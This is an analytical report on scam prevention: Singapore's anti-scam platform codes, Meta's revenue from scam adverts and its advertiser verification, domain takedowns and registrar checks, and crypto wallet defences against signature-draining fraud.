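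Apple's iMessage is a better example of a gap in the registry, because its messages travel over the internet, outside the phone companies' text system. The police describe continuing iMessages from supposed couriers asking for card details to pay a small redelivery fee. In August 2026 Singapore issued a code of practice that covers iMessage and Google's messaging service.

In December 2022, Singapore's phone companies began blocking calls from abroad that falsely displayed a local number. Calls from abroad with Singapore's prefix fell from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. Scammers could still call from a local line that someone else had registered, however, and phone calls remained the third most common method of contact in 2025, with 5,477 scam cases.

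### Adverts in Taiwan

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify financial advertisers, and extended the requirement to all advertisers the next year. Meta calculated internally that, before the extension, about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products. Those adverts brought in about $342 million a year.

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the following year had cut the rate of investment scam adverts by 96% and the rate of adverts that impersonated someone by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verification had a much smaller effect, immediately reducing scam adverts by as much as 29% in the markets that required it.

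The ministry's 96% and Meta's 29% measure different things. The ministry looked at two kinds of scam after a year in which it also built software to scan Meta's adverts, opened a portal for public reports and threatened heavy fines. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam adverts in general. Its staff also found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details, so plenty came from advertisers willing to identify themselves. Identity checks alone probably did not achieve the 96%, and the 29% is a better guide to their effect without the other measures.

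Scam adverts also remained common. Taipei's city government alone notified Meta of 1,763 violations on Facebook between 18 June and 14 July 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Meta removed 95% of the adverts within the required 24 hours, and the authorities fined it over the 77 it missed.

Some of the fraud also moved abroad. Advertisers can target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same adverts more often elsewhere. Meta's staff recognised that both the revenue and the harm had moved to other markets. Taiwanese users still gained, but the global saving must be smaller than the saving in Taiwan. This is a good argument for verifying advertisers everywhere, because blocked adverts would then have no unverified market to move to.

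Counts of scam adverts can also mislead when a platform knows how they are made. Meta learned that Japanese regulators were judging it by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its adverts. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names used in those searches, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company was removing these adverts from its platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. But deleting what an inspector is likely to search for will improve the inspector's results more than it improves the whole platform, and reports from victims are harder to manage in this way.

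### Where Singapore's cases moved

In Singapore, Meta now checks government-issued identification for all Facebook adverts, and checks some Facebook pages according to risk. Scam cases on Facebook were about 38% lower between July and September 2025 than a year earlier, and the police link this to the checks. But cases also fell by 45% over 2025 on Telegram, a messaging app that Meta does not own, so identity checks can't account for all of the fall on Facebook.

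The comparison for the first half of 2026 is more favourable. Facebook cases fell by another 36%, while Telegram cases fell by 2% and all scam cases by 14%. Something specific to Facebook seems to have reduced cases there, and identity checks are a plausible cause.

Scams on TikTok rose 38% in 2025, or by roughly 750 cases, while scams on Facebook fell by more than 3,000. Even if every additional TikTok scam came from a scammer displaced from Facebook, most of the reduction would remain. The authorities put TikTok under the same anti-scam code in September 2025, and its cases fell 16% in the first half of 2026.

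The national figures also show how much fraud moved between types of channel. The 2024 and 2025 channel figures in the table come from ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), and the rest come from the police, who have since revised some of the 2025 counts slightly.

| First contact with the victim | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
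| Social media | 7,726 | 5,913 | 4,488 |
| Messaging apps | 8,358 | 4,670 | 4,636 |
| Phone calls | 2,763 | 3,204 | 1,631 |
| Online shopping platforms | 2,922 | 1,915 | 1,890 |
| All scam cases | 26,563 | 19,644 | 16,821 |

Phone scams rose by 441 in the first half of 2025, while social media and messaging scams together fell by about 5,500. A year later, phone scams had fallen by half. If scammers switched to the phone, they made up for only a small part of the decline, and only briefly. Singapore was also tightening bank controls and restricting suspected money mules during this period, so the platforms' measures can't account for the whole decline. The figures also don't measure how many gangs moved on to victims in other countries.

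### Meta's revenue from scam adverts

Meta's internal documents suggest that it could have stopped more scam adverts and held back partly because of the cost. In late 2024 it projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. Counting only "higher risk" scam adverts, which showed clear signs of fraud, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

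Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate adverts. He said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more to win advert auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids". Meta intended the higher price to make fraud less profitable and reduce the number of people who saw the adverts, although it also earned more from each suspect advert it sold. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

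If the scores are accurate, lowering the threshold for a ban from 95% to 80% would catch many more fraudsters, but between 5% and 20% of the additional advertisers banned would be honest. A company can avoid much of this problem by suspending suspected advertisers until they prove who they are. Meta's staff believed they could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. They estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost because some advertisers could no longer buy adverts. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025, then cancelled the announcement.

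Other rules are harder to defend as protection for honest businesses. A small advertiser could accumulate at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders could accumulate more than 500 strikes. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspect advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

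Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers is the best evidence that stricter enforcement works. In 2024 the company estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The share fell during the crackdown and rose after it ended, so a general change in fraud is a less likely explanation than if the share had only fallen. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

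Meta has since tightened some of its rules. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of its advertising revenue in 2024, and Stone put the share at 70% in December 2025. In 2025 it also extended checks to securities adverts in India and to campaigns in Thailand. Meta said it was already seeing signs that verification worked, but PPC Land, an advertising trade site, noted that Meta gave no figures for the effect. Meta's internal target was to cut the share of revenue from scams and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

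On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, including ones in which AI-made public figures appear to have profited from an investment (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to establish who is behind its adverts, for example through verification, and to share warning signs with banks. Meta rejected the finding, saying that it uses advertiser verification and had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

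### Counting removed accounts

Announcements about scams often include totals like these. In June 2026, Meta, Microsoft and the satellite internet company Starlink joined the FBI in an operation against scam networks that targeted Americans. They deleted more than 1.4 million accounts and seized millions in cryptocurrency, and the FBI arrested 63 people, according to *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

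The 1.4 million accounts could include many that had never contacted anyone, and others whose victims had already paid. Accounts are also easy to replace. In 2022 Meta found a single network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as American soldiers. Because one group can run that many, the number of deletions is a poor measure of how many criminals or victims were affected. The operation deleted about 22,000 accounts for each person arrested. The arrests may matter more, because a scammer in custody can't open another account.

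Singapore's records show only a loose link between removals and harm. In 2025 its police disrupted more than twice as many WhatsApp lines as the year before, while scam cases on WhatsApp fell by a third. In the first half of 2026 they disrupted 19% fewer mobile lines than a year earlier, and scam cases that began with a phone call fell by half. A platform may remove more accounts because it has become better at finding them or because there are more to find. After Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam adverts in three months, Taiwan's police described an "endless loop" of finding scam posts and asking Meta to remove them, Taiwan News reported.

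To estimate the loss prevented, an investigator would need to know how many of the removed accounts were talking to victims, how much those victims would have sent, and how soon the scammers returned. Platforms could publish some of this, such as how many users had replied to an account before they removed it.

### Lures in private chats

The main objection to acting at this stage is that scammers can move into encrypted private chats. In the first half of 2026, messaging apps overtook social media as the most common way for scammers to reach victims in Singapore, but this was because social media scams fell faster. Scams that began on messaging apps also fell, by 2%.

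Scammers who use private chats often still need a public place to find victims. Singapore's police describe adverts for free investment tips that lead to WhatsApp groups, where one scammer plays the mentor and others play satisfied members. Fortune (2025) reports that scammers used AI-generated videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen in Instagram adverts to draw people into WhatsApp groups. In both schemes the persuasion happens in a private group, but the platform running the advert can stop it, so advertiser verification is useful even though it reveals nothing about the later conversation.

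Messaging companies can also act without reading messages if they choose to. Marketing-Interactive reported that scam cases on Telegram in Singapore rose 137.5% in the first half of 2024. Telegram had previously ignored police requests to disrupt criminal activity. Under a law that took effect that year, it now acts on every direction it receives, and its scam cases fell 45% in 2025.

Scams through hijacked accounts are harder to stop because they involve no advert and the message comes from a friend's account. A criminal takes over someone's WhatsApp account and asks that person's contacts for an emergency loan. An alert about unknown senders would not appear. Singapore recorded 391 such cases in the first half of 2026, and the victims typically discovered the fraud only when they checked with the friend. WhatsApp's best chance to intervene is when the criminal logs in. Singapore's new codes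 will require designated platforms to obtain stronger consent from the account holder before they allow a login from an unfamiliar device.

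## The case for taking down fraudulent websites

A scammer can send links to the same website through adverts, texts and encrypted chats. Blocking the website protects everyone who would have clicked later, including people whose messages no platform can read. The attacker who posted fake giveaway notices on GitHub used about one domain for every 1,500 notices, so taking down one website would have disabled many notices at once.

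Phishing websites imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords and financial details, and most have nothing to do with crypto. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) counts 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, or more than 10,000 a day. Its publisher, an industry association called the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), treats each phishing website as one attack. Nobody could examine that many websites by hand, so software has to do most of the detection.

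### The life of a landing page

A landing page needs a domain name, such as example.com, which the scammer buys from a registrar. Another organisation, the registry, runs the ending (.com or .top, for instance) and keeps the official list of domains under it. The scammer then puts the page on a hosting company's computers. The domain costs very little. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, examined 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing and found that nearly half cost $2 or less.

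Once the lures go out and visitors arrive, an automatic scanner, a visitor or the imitated company eventually notices the fraudulent page. A blocklist operator adds its address, and browsers that use the list show a warning in place of the page. Wallets can use similar lists, but *WalletProbe* (2025), a test of browser wallets, found that many wallets' lists of scam addresses were late or incomplete.

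Removing a fraudulent page protects people whose browsers don't use a blocklist. The host can delete the page, or the registrar or registry can suspend the domain. If a criminal has hacked a legitimate website, suspending the domain would also cut off the owner and ordinary visitors, so the host or owner has to remove the fraudulent page instead.

### How long the page stays up

A fake giveaway can do most of its damage within hours, because its lures may go out in a burst and a visitor needs only seconds to sign the wallet request. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that 75% of victims may reach a phishing page before blocklists include it. If so, even a blocklist that eventually caught every page would protect only the last quarter of victims. Finding pages sooner could protect many more. The first hours matter less for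 a fake trading platform, whose victims keep paying for weeks.

Estimates of how long fraudulent websites last range from an hour to four months. Lim and colleagues followed 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024. They judged that criminals had registered about two thirds of the domains for phishing and hacked the rest. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) covers 5,854 domains from scam texts that phone users reported.

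| What the researchers timed | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From a criminal's registration of a domain to its detection by a blocklist | Lim and colleagues | Median 16.3 days |
| From detection to the domain's removal from the registry's list | Lim and colleagues | Average 11.5 days |
| From blocklisting to suspension, among domains suspended within a month | Nosyk and colleagues | Average 61 minutes |
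| Lifetime of domains used in scam texts | *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* | Median 118 days |

Nosyk and colleagues' 61-minute average excludes every domain that survived for more than a month after blocklisting, because those domains might have been hacked websites rather than criminals' own. The average therefore shows how quickly registrars act when they do act, and the 118-day figure for scam texts suggests that they often don't. The 16.3-day figure may overstate the danger, because criminals can leave a newly registered domain idle before sending any lures. None of these figures measures the time from the first victim's visit to the first warning, which largely determines how much victims lose to a giveaway scam.

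Reporting a domain to its registrar seemed to make little difference. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 of the domains, which stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains they did not report. They suggest that registrars may already subscribe to the blocklists or have received other people's reports. But the test could not show whether reports persuade registrars to suspend domains they would otherwise have ignored, because every domain in the sample was suspended within a month anyway. Among the registrars that received reports, some typically acted within minutes, while one took nearly four and a half hours.

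### What browser warnings miss

Two blocklists reach most of the world's internet users. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google Safe Browsing, and Microsoft Edge uses Defender SmartScreen. Together these browsers account for 93.3% of browser use, according to *ReDence* (2026), a paper on detecting scam websites. Adding a fraudulent site to both lists could therefore protect most of them quickly.

However, the lists miss most scam websites. When *ReDence* first checked 4,042 of them, Google Safe Browsing caught 16.3% and SmartScreen caught 15.2%. Security products from Norton and Malwarebytes, which users install themselves, did little better, at 20.1% and 16.0%.

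Between them, the four tools caught 61.2% of the websites that steal passwords but only 17.4% of the others. Fake brokerages and token giveaways mostly belong to the second group, because scammers use them to get deposits and signatures, respectively, rather than passwords. That group mixes many kinds of scam, so the rate for crypto fraud alone could be higher or lower. Still, the browsers' main weakness here is detecting the fraud, since they can already warn almost everybody.

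Blocklists may detect sites that imitate a real brand sooner partly because the brand's owner looks for them. In Lim and colleagues' data, blocklists took a median of 1.4 days from registration to detect domains that imitated the US Postal Service, compared with 42.4 days for phishing domains in general. The researchers suggest that the Postal Service's imitators may face more active monitoring or use simpler tactics. No real company is looking for copies of a fake brokerage with an invented name, so the first person to notice the fraud may be a victim who can't withdraw money.

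### AI website builders

An AI website builder turns a written description into a working website, and many builders also host the result. A builder that does both can refuse the request, check the finished page before anyone visits it, and remove the page later. Often nobody else can remove the page without affecting others. If customers' pages share the builder's own domain, a registrar that suspended the domain would take all of them offline. Nosyk et al. and Lim et al. both excluded such shared domains from their counts, so the lifetimes above are weak evidence of how long pages on AI builders last.

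Stopping a phishing page before publication is attractive because detection tools may miss it later. *PhishGen* (2026), a study of phishing websites made with language models, cites an experiment by Roy and colleagues in which such websites evaded anti-phishing tools as effectively as handmade websites did. But criminals could already copy websites cheaply before AI by using phishing kits, which are packages of ready-made pages. *PhishGen* cites a finding that 90% of kits share at least 90% of their code with another kit. A scammer turned away by a website builder could use a kit, or one of the more compliant open-weight models that Mishra and colleagues tested.

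Builders may therefore achieve more by controlling who can publish a page than by refusing to write one. In a roughly similar case, Nosyk and colleagues found that free web hosting from registrars was associated with 88% more phishing domains. Only 254 of the 14,474 domains came with that offer, so the figure is weak evidence. A builder could require a verified phone number or payment card before a new customer's page goes live. To show that this worked, it would have to report how many people visited fraudulent pages before it removed them, because a count of deleted pages would have the same weakness as Meta's count of deleted accounts.

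### The Brooklyn operation

In October 2026 the Brooklyn District Attorney's office in New York, working with the FBI, seized and disrupted 241 domains and 112 servers that scammers had used to defraud Russian speakers. The investigation had begun three years earlier, according to *Brooklyn DA's office disrupts crypto scam targeting Russian community* (Greig, 2026). Many victims told prosecutors that they had answered Facebook adverts in Russian, and that a supposed investment adviser then phoned and helped them open crypto accounts and transfer money to an investment platform. When they tried to withdraw the money, the scammers locked them out and demanded fees and taxes.

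Several of the websites mentioned US government agencies or wealthy people such as Elon Musk. The scammers used infrastructure in Ukraine and several other Eastern European countries, and investigators carried out search warrants in several countries to reach it. They found victims' details, website data and the software that ran the operation on the servers. The data also showed that the scammers contacted victims again a few weeks after the first fraud and offered to recover the stolen crypto for a fee.

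Prosecutors recovered about $300,000. Greig reports that victims probably lost millions, while EconoTimes' *Brooklyn Prosecutors and FBI Disrupt 241 Crypto Scam Domains* (2026) reports that investigators estimated the losses at tens of millions. If victims lost $10 million, prosecutors recovered 3% of it. Most of the money was gone long before the websites were taken down. Discussing an earlier case, District Attorney Eric Gonzalez told Brooklyn Paper that recovering lost funds "is often impossible" and that his office concentrates on disruption and education.

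That earlier case is better evidence of what a late takedown can achieve. In June 2024 the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office seized 70 domains after more than 20 Brooklyn residents had lost over $1 million (*Brooklyn District Attorney Eric Gonzalez Announces Seizure of 70 Domains*, 2024). The Cyber Post reported that people who were still investing then phoned the office because they had learned of the fraud from the seizure notice on the website. A scammer might blame maintenance for a website that has stopped working, but would find a prosecutor's notice harder to explain away.

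The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office says it also seized the mail server of a network with 70 domains, extracted the contact details of everyone the scammers were writing to, and emailed alerts to more than 1,200 victims. The Brooklyn residents in the 2024 case had lost about $50,000 each on average. If the warnings stopped six people from losing another $50,000 each, they saved as much as the office recovered in October 2026. The actual saving depends on how many recipients were still paying the scammers and how many believed an unexpected email about fraud.

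Over two years the office had disrupted about 400 domains linked to crypto investment fraud, but new scam websites kept appearing quickly, so investigators seized the servers in October 2026. A scammer can replace a domain for a few dollars, whereas a server may hold the victim records and software behind several websites. Seizing the servers will have done more lasting damage than seizing domains if the scammers had no copies elsewhere, but less than two months have passed, which is too little time to judge.

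Research on a different kind of website also suggests caution. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines two waves of domain seizures against businesses that sell attacks that knock other websites offline. After the first wave, visits to the seized domains fell by 80–90%, and one common type of attack fell by about 39% in the researchers' model. The second wave had no significant effect on that type of attack. Visits to a seized domain are bound to fall, so judging Brooklyn's results will also require a measure of harm, such as new complaints from Russian-speaking residents.

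### Cheap domains

A scammer who loses a $2 domain can buy another almost at once. If investigators need hours to document each website, removing sites one at a time takes more work than replacing them. Registrars and hosts can change that by removing many domains together or by making domains harder to buy.

One known website can lead investigators to many others. DomainTools' *Inside a Crypto Scam Nexus* (2025) describes a fake medical crypto project, a fake trading platform and a fake trading app that shared a server. The server was in use from April to August 2025, and most of the domains came from one registrar, Gname. The medical website, which seemed designed to drain wallets, looked unfinished. If Gname had investigated one of the other sites, it might have found the medical site before any victim did.

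Software can make these connections on a larger scale. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one reported web address and looks for the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 addresses that were missing from the researchers' original data, an average of 751 per campaign. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of 90 security scanners, or about 605 per campaign, though a single flag is weak proof. The researchers found no false alarms, but they checked only against top-ranking websites, so the system might still block a small, honest business.

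Hosting can also reveal connections between fraudulent websites. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams sent by message, traced 135 websites to 80 internet addresses, with twelve of the websites at a single address in Japan. Nearly 45% of the websites were on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare often relays traffic between visitors and a website's host, and it can stop relaying traffic to a fraudulent website even when it can't delete the page.

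Registrars can look for domains that one customer buys together. Lim and colleagues found that 7.9% of the phishing domains had similar names and were registered through the same registrar at the same time. This strict test misses criminals who vary the names or spread their purchases over several days. A registrar could identify more of these purchases than outside researchers can because it also sees the customer's account and payment details.

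Nosyk and colleagues give the best evidence for preventing the purchase. They compared combinations of registrar and domain ending, and estimated how the number of phishing domains varied with each policy:

| Registrar's policy | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Lets customers open accounts or register domains automatically through software | 401% more |
| Each extra dollar of discount | 49% more |
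| Restricts who can register, for example by checking identity | 63% fewer |
| Confirms the buyer's email or phone before the sale | 70% fewer |

These differences probably overstate what a change of policy would achieve. The analysis covered 14 factors but not the size of each registrar's business, and a large registrar tends to have more phishing domains simply because it has more domains. The researchers' other analysis, which compared individual phishing domains with legitimate ones, found smaller effects. Restrictions lowered the odds that a domain was malicious by 19%, and a $10 discount raised them by about 14%. Restrictions still seem to deter criminals more than honest buyers, but much of the 63% may reflect restricted endings being less popular with all buyers.

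Many registrars have not tried even simple checks. Of the 31 that the researchers tested, six confirmed that a phone number worked, and only two refused to sell names such as "facebook-login-page". Refusing such names would stop some imitations of well-known brands, but not a brokerage with an invented name. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required proactive action against abuse for general endings such as .com and .top, but they don't cover country endings such as .cn.

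The end of free domains shows how much a single change can do. Freenom gave away domains under .tk and several other country endings until early 2023. In Lim and colleagues' data, .tk domains that criminals had registered for phishing fell from 10,931 in 2022 to 52 in the first ten months of 2024. The researchers suggest that criminals moved to China's .cn, but the timing doesn't fit well, because .cn had 9,234 such domains in 2022, before Freenom's change, then 2,045 in 2023 and 7,060 in 2024. Nosyk and colleagues cite a clearer case of such a move from years earlier. When China's registry tightened its checks and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, spammers switched to other endings.

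Criminals would have fewer places to move if every registrar and registry adopted similar checks. Nosyk and colleagues expect that some would use stolen identities or hack legitimate websites instead. Hacked websites already make up about a third of the phishing domains in Lim and colleagues' data. Checks on new buyers can't prevent these hacks, because an honest customer bought the domain, often years before.

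## The case for warnings and blocks in the wallet

Scammers can replace a website cheaply, but a drainer on the new site still has to request a signature from the victim's wallet. The wallet maker therefore has a chance to stop every theft of this kind, whichever advert, message or website led the victim to it.

AI makes this stage a more attractive place to intervene. Criminals can use it to vary the wording and layout of every lure, which defeats tools that look for copies of known scams, according to the *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* by Beosin, a blockchain security firm. They have much less freedom with the signing request, because it has to contain an instruction that existing programs will carry out. In *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum*, Chen, Luo and colleagues sorted 5,000 fraudulent transactions into only eleven types. Ethereum is the most prominent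 blockchain for smart contracts, and most research on drainers concerns it.

### What the owner signs

The simplest request is a transfer, which names a recipient and an amount and takes effect once the network confirms it. A fake giveaway can disguise a transfer as a claim. Over 300 days ending in October 2023, Chen and colleagues detected 130,637 phishing transactions, which cost victims $341.9 million. In about half of them, the victim called a function with a name such as "Claim" or "SecurityUpdate" and sent ether with the call. Those thefts averaged $277 and made up 5% of the losses.

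Thefts that used a permission to move tokens at a later time cost far more, at $201.9 million. A token approval lets a named address, called the spender, move up to a set amount of one token. Legitimate trading and lending programs need approvals to collect the tokens a customer wants to trade or deposit. Non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which represent one-off items such as digital artworks, have a similar permission that covers an entire collection. About 5% of the 4.2 million approvals Chen and colleagues examined were phishing.

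A permit gives the same permission as an approval, but the owner signs a message instead of sending a transaction. The owner pays no fee, and nothing appears on the ledger until somebody submits the message, which the thief can do later. Chen and colleagues found that 6,414 of 13,877 permits, or 46%, were phishing. But permits were rare, so thieves obtained far more permissions through ordinary approvals.

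In May 2025 Ethereum added account delegation, which lets an ordinary account run a smart contract's code, through a change called EIP-7702. Wallet makers use it to combine several steps into one or to let somebody else pay the transaction fee. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signed authorisation stays in force until the owner revokes or replaces it. If a thief wrote the code, they can empty the whole account, whereas an approval would have exposed a single token.

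Beosin reports that phishing sites present these authorisations as a "wallet upgrade" or an eligibility check. In August 2025, three months after the change, Scam Sniffer recorded two thefts of at least $1 million each by this method, totalling $2.54 million.

### An unlimited approval, step by step

Suppose a user holds 5,000 units of a dollar stablecoin and visits a page that offers a gift of 200 new tokens. The user connects a wallet and presses "Claim". The wallet then shows a request to approve an unfamiliar address to spend an unlimited amount of the stablecoin. Assuming this is how to collect the gift, the user signs.

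| Event | User's balance | What the thief can take |
|---|---|---|
| The user connects the wallet | 5,000 | 0 |
| The user signs the unlimited approval | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The thief moves the tokens | 0 | 0 |
| A friend sends the user 1,000 units | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The user revokes the approval before the thief returns | 1,000 | 0 |

The thief can take the balance or the remaining permission, whichever is smaller. An approval for 200 units would have capped the loss at 200. The unlimited approval also exposes money that arrives later. The contract behind USDT, a widely used dollar stablecoin, does not reduce an unlimited permission when the spender uses it, so the thief could keep withdrawing money.

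The balance does not change when the user signs the approval, so checking it then would reveal nothing. If the thief waits to take the funds, the user can revoke the approval first, but only if they know it exists.

### Blocklists

A wallet can refuse to connect to a listed website, or warn the user when a request involves a listed address. To give that warning, it has to read the whole request. In the example, a wallet that checked only the transaction's destination would find nothing wrong, because the transaction goes to the stablecoin's genuine contract and the thief's address appears only as the spender.

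A new website or address will not be on any list. Beosin says experienced gangs can publish a copy of a crypto project's website within 30 minutes of a major announcement. The lists also depend on fairly few people. During their 300 days of monitoring, Chen and colleagues supplied 42.7% of the phishing addresses that outside contributors reported to Etherscan, a public website for looking up Ethereum transactions.

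Sometimes the victim starts on a genuine website. EconoTimes' *Blockaid Probes Suspected Wallet Attacks at Kintsu, Flap and StonkBrokers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Blockaid was investigating suspicious code on the websites of three crypto projects. The code may have redirected visitors to fraudulent pages when they tried to connect a wallet. Blocking the projects' websites would protect those visitors but also prevent legitimate use, so a wallet maker would do better to block the fraudulent pages and check the signing request.

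### Transaction simulation

Transaction simulation can expose a thief whose address isn't on any blocklist, because it shows what the transaction would do. If the gift page had disguised a transfer as a claim, a simulation would have shown 5,000 units leaving the wallet and nothing arriving. An approval is harder to show because the balance stays the same, so the wallet also has to display the new permission. A permit is a signed message rather than a transaction, so the wallet has to interpret the message.

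*Wallet Probe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) describes how a typical wallet combines these checks. The wallet first examines the raw request for known dangers. It then simulates the transaction, checks the simulated result and shows the user any warning. The simulated result can still be wrong, because some transactions depend on conditions, such as the time, that may change before the network runs them.

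Hu and colleagues tested 39 popular browser wallets and security add-ons and found a way for a thief to exploit every one. Developers had fixed 26 of the reported problems by the time the study came out. Scam Sniffer's report on 2024, *Web3 Phishing Attacks*, describes drainers adapting as wallets improve their detection. Wallet makers therefore have to keep updating their checks, and a request that passes a check may still be unsafe.

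### How accurately software recognises a theft

Chen and colleagues report some of the best detection results, but their method mostly detects thefts after the owner has signed. For approvals and permits, their rules flag an address that empties someone else's balance of a token, had earlier received that person's permission, and is not a known service. A wallet cannot apply this test before the owner signs, because the thief has not yet moved anything.

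On the researchers' dataset, the rules caught 4,999 of 5,000 phishing transactions and raised two false alarms among 13,557 legitimate ones. But the researchers had developed the rules from the same phishing transactions, and the legitimate ones came from prominent investors and developers, who may not behave like ordinary users. A test on a month of Ethereum activity, about 31 million transactions, is therefore more informative. The software flagged 12,050 of them, including 84 false alarms. It missed at least six phishing transactions, but the researchers looked for misses only among addresses that Etherscan had already labelled as phishing.

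This kind of detection can still protect the next victim if it gets the thief's address onto blocklists quickly. The software took an average of 0.39 seconds to check each block of transactions, and Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds. Chen and colleagues also looked for phishing in transactions the network had not yet confirmed. They sent 2,539 alerts, which they say helped 1,980 victims, but they do not estimate how much money the alerts saved.

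Another approach is to examine a contract's code before anyone uses it. *PhishingHook* (De Rosa, Queyrut and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 machine-learning models on 7,000 Ethereum contracts, about half of them phishing. The models averaged about 90% accuracy. The best group, which mostly counted how often each type of instruction appeared in the code, averaged 91.5%.

A wallet could run such a model before the owner signs, but it would do worse on real traffic than these figures suggest. De Rosa and colleagues took 17,455 contracts flagged by Etherscan from a pool of about 4 million. Phishing contracts are therefore probably well under 1% of the total, and a model that is wrong one time in ten would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Their labels are also imperfect, because they treated a contract as legitimate if Etherscan had not flagged it. A thief can also ask the owner to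 approve an ordinary account, which has no code for the model to examine.

The two studies support different uses. Software can recognise known patterns of theft very accurately once the money starts to move. It is harder for software to recognise an unfamiliar thief from the request alone, so many cases will still depend on what the owner decides.

### Whether people heed what they see

Wallet owners often agree to requests they consider dangerous. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, showed 30 people eight simulated requests on the screens of MetaMask, a popular wallet. Participants rated an unlimited approval the riskiest, at 4.33 out of 5, yet 40% would have signed it. Most participants had used wallets for more than a year, so inexperience does not explain the result.

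The 30 participants also had trouble telling a phishing request from a routine one. Again, 40% would have signed the phishing request, compared with 47% for a login to OpenSea, an NFT marketplace. On average, they rated the phishing request slightly less risky than the login. The gap of seven percentage points is only two people, however. None of the participants had money at stake, and the average rating does not show how those who would have signed judged the risk.

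Some of the things people check don't help them spot a scam. In a separate survey of 50 people, Qin and Duan found that 78% checked the token amount and 71% the recipient's address, but 64% mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand. Fake giveaway pages imitate familiar brands, and a thief's address looks as meaningless as an honest contract's.

Qin and Duan built a prototype that explains a request in plain language and points out its risks, and tested it against an ordinary wallet screen in a trial with 128 people. Those who used the prototype identified risky requests more accurately and with less mental effort. In the example above, such a screen might warn that the site could take all 5,000 units now and any that arrive later. However, the trial measured recognition, and the earlier study suggests that some people recognise a risk and sign anyway.

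A wallet maker should not rely on warnings alone. When a request includes an address that thieves have already used to rob other people, the wallet can refuse to sign. When the evidence is weaker, a refusal might stop a legitimate trade, so a clear explanation is better.

### Limits, delays and revoking approvals

Spending limits reduce the loss when every warning fails. A wallet can suggest an approval for the exact amount of a trade and require the owner to opt in to an unlimited one. Beosin also advises wealthy users to keep most of their funds in separate wallets and to use a wallet with a low balance for giveaways. If the user in the example had connected a wallet holding 100 units, the same mistake would have cost 100 instead of 5,000.

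A delay gives the owner time to reconsider or ask somebody else. The delay has to come before the wallet signs, because a thief can use a signed permit at once. The wallet might wait a day before approving an address that the owner has never dealt with. Nobody knows how many thefts this would prevent, and it would hold up trades that depend on today's price.

Qi and colleagues point out that an ordinary Ethereum account cannot enforce detailed spending rules because its checks are fixed. Delegation, which thieves began to exploit in 2025, could change that by letting the account run a trusted program that limits what can leave it.

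Revoking an approval stops the spender from taking anything more, but many victims never do it. In a random sample of 5,000 people who had lost tokens through a fraudulent approval, Chen and colleagues found that 26% later revoked it, 33% moved everything to another address, and 40% did neither. Some of that last group may have had nothing left to protect, but any tokens they received later were at risk.

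Wallet makers could do more because the ledger shows which approvals are still active. A wallet can list them and prompt the owner to revoke any granted to an address newly linked to theft. It cannot find a permit this way until the thief submits it.

### Why drainer losses fell

Thefts by drainers fell in 2025, as we would expect if these defences work. According to Scam Sniffer, losses fell from $494 million in 2024 to $83.85 million in 2025, and the number of victims from 332,000 to 106,106. In 2023, drainers took $295 million from 324,000 victims.

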